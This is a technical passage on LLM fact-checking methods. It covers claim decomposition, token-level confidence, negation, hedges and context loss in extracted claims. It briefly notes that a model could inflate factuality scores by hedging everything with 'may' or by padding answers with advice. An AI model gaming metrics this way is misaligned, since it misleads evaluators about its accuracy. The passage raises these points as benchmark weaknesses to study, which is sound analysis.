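If each claim independently has a 0.9 probability of being true, a sentence with two claims has a 0.81 probability of being wholly true, and a sentence with four has a 0.66 probability. A model that gets 90% of its claims right could therefore make at least one error in about a third of its four-claim sentences. For a four-claim sentence to have a 90% chance of being wholly true, each claim would need a probability of about 0.974. When the claims have different probabilities, the sentence's probability is the product of those probabilities.

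The probability that a sentence is wholly true shouldn't depend on how finely one splits it, as long as the parts together have the same meaning. If the sentence about the French population is split into three independent parts, each with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all three are true is about 0.73. The sentence has the same probability when treated as a single claim.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the general formula replaces each p with the probability of a claim given that all the earlier ones are true:

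P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

Suppose the probability that Marrant studied in Vienna is 0.9, and that if she did, she certainly studied all three subjects there. The three claims are then either all true or all false, so each has a probability of 0.9, and so does the whole sentence. Multiplying the three probabilities would wrongly give 0.73.

Errors can also be mutually exclusive. If a four-claim sentence never contains more than one error, and each claim is wrong 10% of the time, then 40% of such sentences contain an error, leaving 60% wholly true. In general, if each of n claims has probability p of being true, the probability that the whole sentence is true lies between 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, and p. For four claims at 0.9, the range is 0.6 to 0.9, and independence gives about 0.66, near the bottom.

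In practice, errors seem to cluster. In Min and colleagues' data, 58.3% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies were supported. If facts were independent and every sentence had four of them, 85% of sentences would mix supported and unsupported facts (1 − 0.583⁴ − 0.417⁴). The actual share was 40%. The comparison is rough because sentences differ in length, and a sentence with a single fact can't be mixed. But the gap is large, so multiplying the probabilities of individual facts would probably understate how many sentences are wholly true.

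Part of the clustering comes from differences between the people in the biographies. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer in the data, so its errors were concentrated in sentences about obscure people. Facts can also depend on each other. Min and colleagues found some that were irrelevant because they elaborated on an earlier unsupported fact.

The labelling rules can add to the clustering. Dentan and colleagues tell annotators that if an answer names the wrong person and then gives a birth date, the date is also incorrect, even if it is right for the person named. One mistake then leads to two claims being labelled incorrect. This is reasonable from a reader's point of view, but it means some of the dependence in the data comes from the instructions rather than the model.

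A single verdict on the sentence also discards information. Wang and colleagues count a sentence as refuted if the evidence refutes any part of it, and as undecided if the evidence refutes no part but is insufficient for at least one. One of their sentences says that rinsing the mouth with glucose delays fatigue and that the cyclist Chris Froome did this in the 2015 Tour de France. The evidence supports the claim about glucose but doesn't settle the one about Froome, so the whole sentence counts as undecided and the verdict doesn't show that the glucose claim was supported.

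### Sentences that assert nothing

In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, annotators sorted 2,907 sentences from long answers in Chinese. They classified 2,484 as factual, 258 as opinions and 64 as instructions, such as "Don't blindly follow the trend anymore." The other 101 included rhetorical questions and sentences that only connect parts of an answer. About one sentence in seven therefore made no factual claim to check.

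A language model still assigns a probability to every token in these sentences. One can compute a confidence score for "Don't blindly follow the trend anymore", but the sentence makes no claim that could be true or false. At best, the score indicates how predictable the wording was.

The formula for the whole sentence doesn't help either, because when a sentence has no claims, n is zero and p⁰ is 1, which makes an instruction certainly true. Suppose an answer has eight factual sentences, six of them wholly true, and two sentences of advice. The share of true sentences is 75% without the advice and 80% if the advice counts as true, so a model could improve its score by adding advice.

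Papers also differ in how they treat refusals. Dentan and colleagues label a statement such as "I did not find any information" as correct, because the model hasn't made anything up. Min and colleagues leave out answers in which the model declines to answer. Both choices are defensible, but a cautious model would look more accurate under Dentan and colleagues' rule.

### Matching claims to tokens

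One way to keep the many-to-many relation is to extract the claims first and then find the tokens that match each one. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) does this for biographies that a language model has generated. GPT-4 splits a biography into atomic claims. A language model then receives each claim with its original sentence and lists, in their original order, the words in the sentence that help derive the claim. Finally, a program locates these words in the biography and looks up the generating model's probabilities at those positions.

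For the claim "Ilse Marrant studied law in Vienna", a good list would be "She, studied, law, there". With the nine tokens numbered from 1 to 9, the claim receives the set {1, 2, 7, 8}, which is the last column of the table. Any later calculation of the claim's confidence uses only the scores at these four positions. (Fadeeva and colleagues work with whole words, so a word that consists of several tokens gets one combined score.)

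Decontextualization makes the matching harder. The claim contains "Ilse Marrant" and "Vienna", but the second sentence uses "She" and "there", and the language model has to recognize that these refer to the same person and place. If it lists "Vienna" instead of "there", the program won't find that word in the sentence. Fadeeva and colleagues could not match about 5% of the claims in biographies by the open model Vicuna 13b, and left them out of their evaluation. The language model doing the matching had either declined to answer or given words that were not in the original.

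Dentan and colleagues consider a 5% failure rate unacceptable for many applications. A typical ChatGPT biography in Min and colleagues' data has about 35 atomic facts, so at this rate one or two would receive no score. If the missing claims are unusually complex or unclear, leaving them out could also make a method look better than it is. The 5% covers only the failures that a program can detect. For example, if the language model listed "botany" for the law claim, the program would find the word and accept a wrong match.

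Fadeeva and colleagues also use the matches to show readers which parts of a text to doubt. They highlight the tokens of every claim whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, except for tokens that also belong to a reliable claim. In the Marrant biography, if only the law claim is unreliable, this method highlights only "law", because "She", "studied" and "there" also belong to the claims about botany and chemistry.

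The rule can also hide an error. In the earlier example, Marrant moved to Graz in 1951 and to Vienna in 1953, so the claim that she moved to Vienna in 1951 is false. But each word of that claim also belongs to one of two true claims, that she moved to Vienna and that she moved in 1951. A system following the rule would therefore highlight nothing, even if it scored all three claims correctly.

*BALTO* (2026), which describes a method for training models to make fewer false statements, uses text search instead of a list of words. A language model extracts and checks the claims, then copies out the pieces of text that are wrong. A program searches the answer for an exact copy of each piece. If it finds none, it searches again while ignoring formatting marks, then while ignoring spaces, and then with formatting, spaces and punctuation all standardized. It then identifies the tokens that overlap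 the matched characters.

That last step is difficult because the same characters can correspond to different tokens. A model might write "1951" as "19" and "51", while the tokenizer, given the finished text, produces a single token. The program compares the two sequences of tokens. If they differ, it rebuilds the answer from the original tokens one at a time and records which characters each one contributes. When *BALTO* can't isolate the erroneous part of a claim, it marks the entire claim. For the law claim, this would penalize "She studied" and "there" along with "law", even though those words also state true facts.

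Tracing claims back to whole sentences also fails often. Wang and colleagues started with 6,953 claims that human annotators had written down without recording where in the answer each came from. For each claim, a program ranked the answer's sentences by how similar they were in meaning, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the top sentence explicitly contained or supported the claim. If it didn't, GPT-5.1 judged the next sentence, and the program discarded the claim after five sentences had failed. This left 5,908 claims. Two people reviewed 500 of GPT-5.1's decisions and agreed with 97.4% and 95.2% of them, so errors by GPT-5.1 probably don't account for most of the discarded claims.

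A more likely cause is that some claims have no single source sentence. A strict judge could reject every sentence of the Marrant biography as the source of the law claim, because no sentence contains the whole claim. However, Wang and colleagues' 15% loss and Fadeeva and colleagues' 5% loss are not directly comparable, because the claims came from different sources and the matching had different goals.

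### Cutting the text by rule

Dentan and colleagues avoid matching altogether. They object that having a language model extract the claims takes at least as much computation as writing the text did, and that the result can change from one run to the next. Their alternative is a short program that cuts the text directly:

1. It splits the text into words and punctuation marks, using an ordinary word splitter, because the tokenizers of language models differ.
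2. It starts a new piece at every punctuation mark and every stopword (a very common word such as "and", "in" or "the"), unless the item just before was also one of these.
3. It starts a new piece after any word that ends in a full stop, since the word splitter often leaves full stops attached.
4. It converts the starting points into token positions, so that every token belongs to exactly one piece.

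Applying these steps by hand to the first two sentences of the Marrant biography gives six pieces:

> Ilse Marrant moved | to Vienna | in 1951. | She studied botany | , chemistry | and law there.

Splitting all the answers in the benchmark took 6 seconds, or 0.2% of the estimated time the models needed to write them. The program always gives the same result for the same text and always finds the tokens, so a company could run it while a model is writing. It also keeps the price "$1,699" in one piece, so nobody has to judge the dollar sign separately. So far it covers only English, French, Spanish and German, which have similar punctuation and stopwords.

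The main problem is that the pieces often make no sense alone. An annotator can judge ", chemistry" only by reading the words before it, and can't tell whether "to Vienna" is true without knowing who went there. The same problem affects confidence methods that use an entailment model, because such a model needs text with a recognizable meaning. To use these methods on their benchmark, Dentan and colleagues had to supply the eight tokens before and after the token in question.

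The program also removes the overlaps in the table. "She studied" belongs to all three claims about her subjects, but the program assigns it only to the piece about botany. If the model gave "studied" a low probability because it was unsure whether Marrant studied anything, the score for botany would fall, but the scores for chemistry and law would not change. In the first sentence, the program divides what VeriScore would treat as one claim into three pieces. The pieces, which Dentan and colleagues call claims, are closer to phrases. The answers averaged 24.5 tokens and 5.3 pieces, or between four and five tokens per piece, compared with about fifteen tokens per claim in Farquhar and colleagues' biographies.

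People and models can still label the pieces fairly consistently. Dentan and colleagues had four small open models answer questions with known Wikipedia sources, which produced 6,448 answers with 34,145 pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 separately labelled each piece correct or incorrect, using excerpts from the Wikipedia page, and agreed with a kappa of 0.753. Dentan and colleagues had dropped an earlier neutral label because it caused most of the disagreements. Two human annotators agreed only slightly more than the models, with a kappa of 0.797 on a sample of 100 answers.

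To get more reliable labels, Dentan and colleagues kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every piece of it. They also removed seven answers for technical reasons. This left 4,873 answers with 20,751 pieces. The remaining labels are good, since in a new sample of 200 of these answers, the human annotators' agreement with each other rose to 0.922 and their agreement with the models' labels was 0.821 and 0.848. The confidence methods tested on the filtered set reached AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.77.

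However, the filter removed many of the longer answers. The discarded answers averaged 8.5 pieces, compared with 4.3 for those kept. Longer answers may well be more ambiguous, but the formula for whole sentences predicts some of this difference even if they are not. If two labellers agree on each piece 95% of the time, independently, they agree on all of a four-piece answer 81% of the time and on all of a nine-piece answer only 63% of the time. The benchmark results therefore mostly cover short answers with clear errors, and a method that does well on them may do worse on a long biography.

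## Negation and other words that change what a claim says

Some short words, such as "not", change what the rest of a sentence claims. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) cites a count that found some form of negation in about a quarter of English sentences. Besides "not", the forms include "never", "unlucky", "refuse" and "a lack of". The scope of such a word is the part of the text it applies to, and anyone who splits a sentence into claims has to work out the scope first.

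### What "not" applies to

Take an invented sentence about a scientist and a prize that a committee gives each year in several fields:

> She did not win the prize in 1998 for chemistry.

In the event notation from the section on what counts as one claim, this becomes

¬∃e [winning(e) ∧ agent(e, she) ∧ object(e, the prize) ∧ time(e, 1998) ∧ field(e, chemistry)]

where ¬ means "not", ∃e means "there was an event e" and ∧ means "and". The sentence denies that any single event meets all five conditions. It doesn't reveal which condition fails. The table compares it with the three shorter claims that a careless splitter might list.

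| What happened | The whole sentence | She did not win the prize | She did not win in 1998 | She did not win for chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She never won | true | true | true | true |
| She won only in 1997, for chemistry | true | false | true | false |
| She won only in 1998, for physics | true | false | false | true |
| She won in 1998, for chemistry | false | false | false | false |

None of the shorter claims follows from the sentence, because each can be false when the sentence is true. A speaker who stresses "1998" may suggest that she won in another year, but the written sentence doesn't entail this.

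A positive sentence can safely be split at "and", because A ∧ B entails both A and B. The negation ¬(A ∧ B) entails only ¬A ∨ ¬B, meaning that at least one of the two is false. Splitting it into ¬A and ¬B can therefore produce a false claim from a true sentence. If A is true and B is false, for example, ¬(A ∧ B) is true but ¬A is false. A negated "or" can normally be split, because ¬(A ∨ B) entails both ¬A and ¬B. "She did not study botany or law" therefore normally splits into two negated claims.

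The error can be large. Suppose nobody wins the prize twice, and there is a 0.6 probability that she ever won it. If she won, there is a 0.5 probability that it was in 1998, and if she won in 1998, there is a 0.5 probability that it was for chemistry. The probability that she won in 1998 for chemistry is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the original sentence has a probability of 0.85 and is very likely true. The splitter's list includes "She did not win in 1998", which has a probability of 0.7, and "She did not win the prize", which is probably false, with a probability of 0.4.

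Negation also reverses the effect of leaving out detail. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) give the example that a man who has a dog must have an animal, but a man who has no dog may still have another animal, such as a cat. Similarly, removing a date or a place from a positive sentence usually produces a weaker claim that still follows from the original, while removing one from a negated sentence produces a stronger claim that may be false.

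Sometimes "not" applies to only a small part of the sentence. In another of Truong and colleagues' examples, "Not the first time that they pulled that off", it negates only "the first time". The correct list of claims therefore includes the positive claim that they pulled it off.

TriQua keeps "not" inside the relation, and Liu and colleagues explicitly forbid its splitter from extracting a positive relation with the negation as a qualifier. The prize sentence therefore becomes the triple (she, did not win, the prize) with the qualifiers 1998 and chemistry. The reason is fairly clear from the scoring method, which counts the triple as a separate unit. Moving "not" into a qualifier would leave the triple (she, won, the prize), a claim that isn't in the text.

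The rule doesn't remove the problem entirely. The checker has the whole fact, so it can correctly accept that fact if she won in 1997. But if she did win in 1998 for chemistry, and the checker marks "did not win" as the error, both qualifiers still count as correct, as with the wrong population figure for France. The sentence then scores 67% even though it is completely false.

### One token among many

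Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the truth of its claim while the other words stay the same. The table shows two sentences about the singer Madonna, who was born in Michigan, with invented probabilities for every token after her name.

| Sentence | was | not | born | in | Paris | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madonna was born in Paris | 0.60 | – | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.00162 |
| Madonna was not born in Paris | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.000054 |

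The false sentence has a product 30 times as high as the true one. This is because people rarely write about where someone was not born, which makes "not" an unlikely next word, and not because the model has more confidence in the false claim. The products of the two sentences don't have to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial must. Rescaling them so that they do would give the false claim a confidence of 97%.

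The score for "Paris" also means different things in the two sentences. In the positive sentence, 0.01 is low because the model assigns a higher probability to another birthplace, and this is useful evidence of an error. In the negated sentence, 0.05 is low mainly because the model could have named thousands of other cities, nearly all of which would have made the sentence true.

Cutting a sentence into pieces can separate "not" from the words it applies to. Dentan and colleagues' program, which starts a new piece at a stopword unless the item before was also a stopword or a punctuation mark, handles the negated sentence as follows:

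1. "Madonna" opens the first piece.
2. "Was" is a stopword, so it starts a new piece.
3. "Not" is also a stopword, but it follows another one, so it stays in the same piece.
4. "Born" is an ordinary word and joins them.
5. "In" is a stopword after an ordinary word, so it starts another piece, and "Paris" joins it.

The result is

> Madonna | was not born | in Paris

The last piece contains the most important name but not the negation. The probability of "not" affects only the middle piece, and may not count even there, because Dentan and colleagues leave stopwords out when they combine token scores. *MUCH-segmenter*, the software documentation by Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, has a similar example, which splits "No, Xining is the largest city in Qinghai" into "No, Xining", "is the largest city" and "in Qinghai". Here "No" denies something outside the sentence, presumably in the question.

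The eight tokens of context that Dentan and colleagues give an entailment model on either side of a token are enough for the short Madonna sentence. But in "It is not true that Madonna, who grew up in a suburb of Detroit, was born in Paris", "not" comes 17 tokens before "Paris" if each word and punctuation mark is one token. The entailment model would receive "a suburb of Detroit, was born in Paris" and could reasonably treat it as a positive statement. (Probes trained on a model's internal activations can also fail on negation, and some give reversed results.)

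### How models complete negated sentences

These examples assume that the model responds to "not" correctly, but early tests suggested that models hardly responded to it. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on 72 simple sentences that began like "A robin is a" or "A robin is not a". The paper compared the probabilities BERT gave to a matching ending ("bird") and a mismatched one ("tree"). BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in all of the positive sentences and none of the negated ones.

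That result partly reflects what people write. BERT had learned to predict likely text, and hardly anyone has a reason to write "A robin is not a tree", even though it is true. Ettinger also tried 16 sentences from a later study. The larger version of BERT preferred the true ending in every natural negated sentence, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", but in none of the less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very". Ettinger suspects that the natural statements were more common in the training data.

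*Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini et al., 2021) reports cases where "not" made no visible difference even to the probability. BERT's top prediction was "Apple" for both "iOS is developed by" and "iOS is not developed by", with a log probability of −1.8 in each case. A confidence score based on that token would be the same for the true statement and the false one.

Larger models didn't always do better. Truong and colleagues had models complete sentences such as "An expectorant isn't a type of" and measured how much of the probability of their top predictions went to known wrong answers, such as "medicine". This error was 0.083 for a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 0.172 for the much larger GPT-3, and 0.195 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The error rose sharply in smaller models when the positive version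 of the sentence came first, apparently because these models tended to repeat words they had just seen.

Models from 2025 and 2026 still make this kind of mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Their 105,048 examples came from six benchmarks and used four forms of negation. When a model had answered the positive question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

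Some of the repeated answers may be sensible responses to a strange question, since "What is not the capital of Spain?" looks like a typing mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but the questions are still unusual. The experiment also tests answers to negated questions, not the negated statements a model writes in a biography. The rates are therefore probably a poor estimate of how often ordinary text contains such errors.

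The six open models repeated their original answer to the negated question more often when they were more confident in that answer. Knowing a fact well made an error under negation more likely, although one would expect a model that firmly knows the capital of Spain to name another city easily. Confidence in "Madrid" therefore can't serve as confidence in an answer to the negated question.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) help explain how a model can respond to "not" and still be wrong. They gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" with and without "not", and compared the odds of two possible answers. The right answer was the more likely one for 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Yet in more than 95% of pairs, adding "not" shifted the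 odds towards the right answer for the negated prompt.

For example, suppose a model gives "frog" a probability of 0.60 and "dog" 0.02 after the positive prompt, and 0.30 and 0.20 after the negated one. The odds of "frog" over "dog" have fallen from 30:1 to 1.5:1, so "not" has clearly affected the model's output. But "frog" is still the most probable token, so a method that checks only the top token would detect no change.

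Zhou and colleagues traced much of the failure to attention, the part of a model that carries information between tokens. In the later layers, attention promoted words that often occur near "amphibian", regardless of "not". Switching off this late attention raised accuracy on negated prompts from 45% to 66% in one model and from 51% to 68% in another. These are the best results across all the layers they tried, so they somewhat overstate the gain. Yoon and colleagues found that when models failed, they still processed the negation, but too weakly. They trained one model to make larger corrections when it was more confident in its original answer. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training and from 47% to 85% on other kinds, with little loss of general ability. The weakness therefore seems fixable, at least for questions of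 this form.

Most of these tests only add or remove a negation. CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions that Rezaei and Blanco use, also tests scope, meaning what the negation applies to. People rewrote each passage in three ways, by paraphrasing the negated statement, changing the scope of the negation, or removing it. A model then answers the same question about the original and each rewrite. The best small model that Rezaei and Blanco list, which has 3 billion parameters, answered 73% of the questions correctly but got all four versions right only 42% of the time. If its errors were independent, the expected figure would be 29% (0.733⁴).

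### Negation in entailment models

Methods that check claims usually rely on an entailment model, and if that model misses a "not", it can mistake a refutation for support. The same error can distort confidence estimates that group answers by meaning. Suppose a language model writes "Madonna was born in Paris" in six of ten samples and "Madonna was not born in Paris" in four. The entropy over the two meanings is 0.67 nats. If the entailment model put all ten answers in one group, the entropy would be zero and the language model would appear certain.

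Older entailment models handled negation poorly, partly because of their training data. Rezaei and Blanco describe earlier work showing that the standard datasets contain few negations and that removing them often leaves the correct label unchanged. That work also introduced a harder test, built from 500 pairs of texts from each of three datasets. A negation was added to the main verb of the first text, the second or both, and people labeled the new pairs.

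Hosseini and colleagues trained BERT on each dataset and compared its accuracy on the ordinary test pairs and the new ones.

| Dataset | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with added negation |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (three labels) | 89.5% | 44.2% |
| MNLI (three labels) | 83.0% | 60.6% |
| RTE (two labels) | 70.0% | 65.5% |

BERT wrongly labeled "Green cards are not becoming more difficult to obtain" as entailing "Green card is now difficult to receive." Some of the test labels are wrong, including one that Hosseini and colleagues point out, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of 45 points. Extra training on negated sentences raised accuracy on the negated RTE pairs to 74.5% but barely helped with the other two datasets.

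Instruction training helped much more. In Truong and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the negated SNLI pairs rose from 26.7% for GPT-3 to 64.0% for InstructGPT, and to 67.3% when the prompt mentioned that the task required reasoning about negation. The exception was a two-label test of the dog-and-animal pattern, on which InstructGPT scored 47.0%, and 40.0% with the extra instruction. Truong and colleagues suspect the model applied the rule for positive sentences to negated ones.

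Newer models can still be sensitive to how a question expresses negation. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences with words such as "probably" and "might". Rewording the same negation, for example from "Is it incorrect that" to "Is it not correct that", changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from English usage, since people often ask "Is it not correct that...?" when they expect the answer yes. A claim checker should still avoid negated questions where it can, and use the same wording for every claim.

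Hasan and colleagues also found that many models favored one answer whatever the question. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where the answer was yes and questions where it was no, and used the lower of the two as its score. A model that is right on 95% of the yes questions and 20% of the no questions scores 20%, although its average is 57.5%. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above chance. Most of the models were open, so the result may not hold for the strongest commercial systems. It is still a good reason to test a checker separately on claims that the evidence supports and claims that it doesn't.

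### Conditions, attributions and quantifiers

"If" can also make a splitter produce claims that the text never made. "If it rains tomorrow, the club will cancel the match" asserts neither that it will rain nor that the club will cancel. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.1, and the club cancels with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.02 if it doesn't. On the usual reading, confidence in the sentence is 0.9, the probability of cancellation given rain. The probability that the club cancels at all is only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.11, so a splitter that drops the condition would attach far too high a confidence, 0.9, to the claim that the club will cancel.

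TriQua stores conditions as qualifiers. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the definition of a convex function becomes the triple ("A real-valued function", "is called", "convex"), with the geometric condition attached as a qualifier. This works as long as the checker reads the qualifier along with the triple. The triple alone is false as a general statement, because many real-valued functions aren't convex.

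An attribution puts one claim inside another. "Critics said that the film was slow" can be true even if the film was fast, because it only states what critics said. TriQua treats the attribution as the main fact, with the critics as subject, "said" as relation and the reported claim as object. This is faithful to the sentence, but a text could then repeat a false rumor, attribute it correctly and be scored as fully correct. If readers mainly care about the rumor, a checker should score it as a separate claim and record that the text only reports it. Unlike "said", the verb in "Critics discovered that the film was a copy" normally commits the writer to the film being a copy.

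The position of "not" also matters. "Critics did not say that the film was slow" is true if they never mentioned its pace. "Critics said that the film was not slow" is true only if they praised or at least defended its pace. The two sentences use nearly the same words, but neither entails the other.

Quantifiers such as "few" and "not all" work partly like negation. Truong and colleagues' examples include "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had", which entails that some people have not had them, but not that nobody has. A sentence can usually be split at "and" into separate claims, but not when "few" applies to both parts. Suppose that of ten critics, five liked a film's plot, six liked its acting and only one liked both. "Few critics liked both the plot and the acting" is true, but "Few critics liked the plot" is false, because half of them did. Replacing "few" with "most"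 would reverse the meaning without changing any other token.

### Hedges and the confidence inside a claim

A hedge such as "probably" differs from these words because it states a degree of confidence. Confidence in P is therefore different from confidence in "probably P". For example, if P is the claim that one roll of a fair die will be higher than 2, the probability of P is 4/6, or about 0.67. But anyone who knows that the die is fair can be practically certain that P is probable. If the die then shows 1, P was false, but "probably P" still correctly described the chances before the roll.

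The same distinction applies to "Ilse Marrant probably studied law." A model might have a confidence of 0.7 that she did. The hedged sentence then accurately reports that confidence, and giving the sentence itself a score of 0.7 would confuse confidence that she studied law with confidence that she probably did. Whether "probably" is justified also depends on whose evidence we consider, since an archivist with Marrant's university records could be certain either way.

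Hasan and colleagues treat "probably P" as true when P has a probability of at least 0.5. Several of the inferences they test follow from this reading, and others do not.

| Starting point | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Probably P | P is possible | yes |
| Probably P | Certainly P | no |
| Possibly P | Probably P | no |
| Probably (P and Q) | Probably P | yes |
| Probably P; probably Q | Probably (P and Q) | no |

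Unlike a negated sentence, a hedged sentence can be split at "and" if every part keeps the hedge. Recombining the parts is unsafe because two claims can each be probable when their combination is not. If P and Q are independent and each has a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true is only 0.49. The order of a hedge and a negation also matters. If the probability that she studied law is 0.7, "It is not certain that she studied law" is true, but "It is certain that she did not study law" is false.

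TriQua's instructions keep words such as "can" and "may" inside the relation, which prevents a splitter from turning "may have studied" into "studied". This preserves the original meaning, but a model could easily inflate its factuality score by adding "may" to everything, because a claim like "Marrant may have studied law" is hard to refute.

*Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur, 2024) avoids this by separating the hedge from the answer before checking the answer. In one example, a language model splits a response into the answer "Joseph Warwick" and the phrase "highly unlikely". The model then compares the answer with the correct one, and a table based on a survey of how people understand such phrases converts the hedge into a probability. These probabilities can be used to test calibration. If a model attaches "probably"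 to ten answers, the table gives that word a value of 0.7, and seven of the answers are right, the hedges are perfectly calibrated. A method that deleted the hedges would just count three errors.

Chaudhry and colleagues also trained two sizes of Google's Gemini 1.0 to add hedges that matched the models' own confidence. They tried placing the hedge before, within and after the answer, and placing it after gave the best calibration. This is plausibly because a model writes one token at a time, so a hedge at the end can depend on the answer already given.

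Their method worked well on trivia questions, where each answer contained one claim, so the hedge could only apply to that claim. In longer sentences, it is less clear what a hedge applies to. In "Marrant probably moved to Vienna in 1951 and studied law there", the writer may doubt the move, the year, the law studies or all of them, and a program that removes "probably" has to decide which claims to assign the word's value of 0.7.

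## Claims that depend on several sentences or paragraphs

A name, condition or denial can be in a different sentence from the claim it affects, sometimes several paragraphs away. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) had a language model pick up to three sentences that together gave the best evidence for or against a claim from Wikipedia. When it picked more than one, they were on average 8.7 sentences apart in the sources that articles cite and 14.6 apart in the articles themselves. These are distances between pieces of evidence, not between parts of a claim's wording, but they suggest how far apart related information is in ordinary prose.

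### Five ways a claim reaches beyond its sentence

The examples in the table are invented. In each, the claim of interest depends on both sentences.

| What the claim depends on | Example | Tokens needed | Are they enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier name | Ilse Marrant moved to Vienna. She studied law there. | The second sentence, "Ilse Marrant" and "Vienna" | Usually, if only one person fits the name |
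| An earlier condition | Suppose people stopped buying gold jewelry. The price of gold could halve. | Both sentences, including "Suppose" | Enough to state the claim, but not to score it by multiplying |
| The other side of a comparison | Most airlines burn ordinary jet fuel. The new fuel cuts emissions by 80%. | The second sentence and "ordinary jet fuel" | Only if the text names the other side |
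| A cause or a sequence | The factory closed. The river recovered. | Both sentences | No, because no token states the link |
| A later denial | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. This is a myth. | Both sentences | No, because the denial reverses the first sentence |

The condition about jewelry is part of the claim, but its probability shouldn't be part of the score. The model could have raised many other scenarios, so it might give the first sentence, which states the condition, a probability of 0.001, and the second a probability of 0.4 given the first. The product, 0.0004, mostly measures how unlikely the model was to pick this scenario. The 0.4 is closer to what a reader wants because the model computed it with the condition already in the text.

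In the example of the factory and the river, the claim that the closure helped the river recover has no tokens apart from those that describe the two events. Suppose a model's confidence that both events happened is 0.9, and its confidence that the closure helped the river recover, if both happened, is 0.3. Its confidence in the causal claim is then 0.27, although its confidence in each event is at least 0.9. A connecting word such as "because" would give the causal link its own token, but writers often leave such words out.

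Later denials are the hardest case for token probabilities because a model writes from left to right. Fadeeva and colleagues build their claim scores from the probability of each word given the words before it, so the scores for "visible from the Moon" are final before the model writes "This is a myth". Including the second sentence's probability doesn't help either. If the first sentence has a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.8, their product, 0.24, is the probability of writing both sentences. It doesn't measure the model's confidence that the wall is visible or its confidence in the denial.

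A splitter that processes one sentence at a time, as FActScore's does, would probably list "the wall is visible" as one of the text's claims. A fact-checker would then mark it false, and the text would lose points for a statement it correctly rejects.

### How often extracted claims lose their context

In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much context is lost when a program extracts claims from long answers. They gave 14 real user prompts to GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B and split the answers with SAFE, an extractor that also tries to make each fact understandable on its own. This produced 451 facts, an average of 24.5 per response.

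Four annotators checked every fact for missing context. They also looked for missing facts, which were relations of time or cause that an answer expressed but no extracted fact captured. A program marked the parts of each answer that appeared in none of the facts, and the annotators decided whether those parts expressed such a relation.

The annotators found that 12.68% of the facts were incomplete. Of these, 51% left out a condition, 38% were unclear about which person or thing they referred to, 6% lacked the other side of a comparison, and the rest had other problems. The annotators also found an average of 1.24 missing facts per response.

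These percentages are rough, since there were only about 57 incomplete facts, all from one extractor. SAFE already replaces pronouns, which probably lowers the share of ambiguous names. "Condition" is also a broad category that includes dates and sources a fact needs, such as "as of 2023". The threshold was also lower for incomplete facts, which needed only one confident annotator, than for missing facts, which needed a majority.

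The paper's main example is an answer containing the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. SAFE extracts the drop but leaves out the condition, which turns a hypothetical claim into a prediction about the real market. A fact-checker could reject that prediction for lack of evidence, although the original claim may be reasonable. The answer also uses the word "making" to connect a cause with its effect, but none of the facts SAFE extracts includes that connection.

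VeriFact, the method that Liu, Zhang and colleagues propose, adds a repair step between extracting the facts and checking them:

1. Three language models look for incomplete facts, name the type of problem and explain it. They also look for missing relations in the stretches of text that no fact covers.
2. The method accepts a problem if any of the three models reports it. Each model agreed only weakly with the human annotators, but together they found 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing ones.
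3. A language model adds the missing context to each incomplete fact, and writes a new fact for each missing relation.

In the gold example, the repaired fact would include the disappearance of jewelry demand, and a new fact would state the causal link. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that wrongly flagging a complete fact as incomplete does little harm, because the fact should still be correct after rewriting. That seems too optimistic, since unnecessary additions can make a fact harder to check.

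They tested the method on answers they picked because SAFE's facts for those answers often had these problems. The error rates in the table are therefore much higher than the 12.68% in the first study, and the two shouldn't be compared.

| Method | Incomplete facts | Missing facts per response | Human-written facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
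| Factcheck-GPT | 41.7% | 1.46 | 72.5% |
| VERIFY | 43.4% | 0.51 | 78.7% |
| VeriFact | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |

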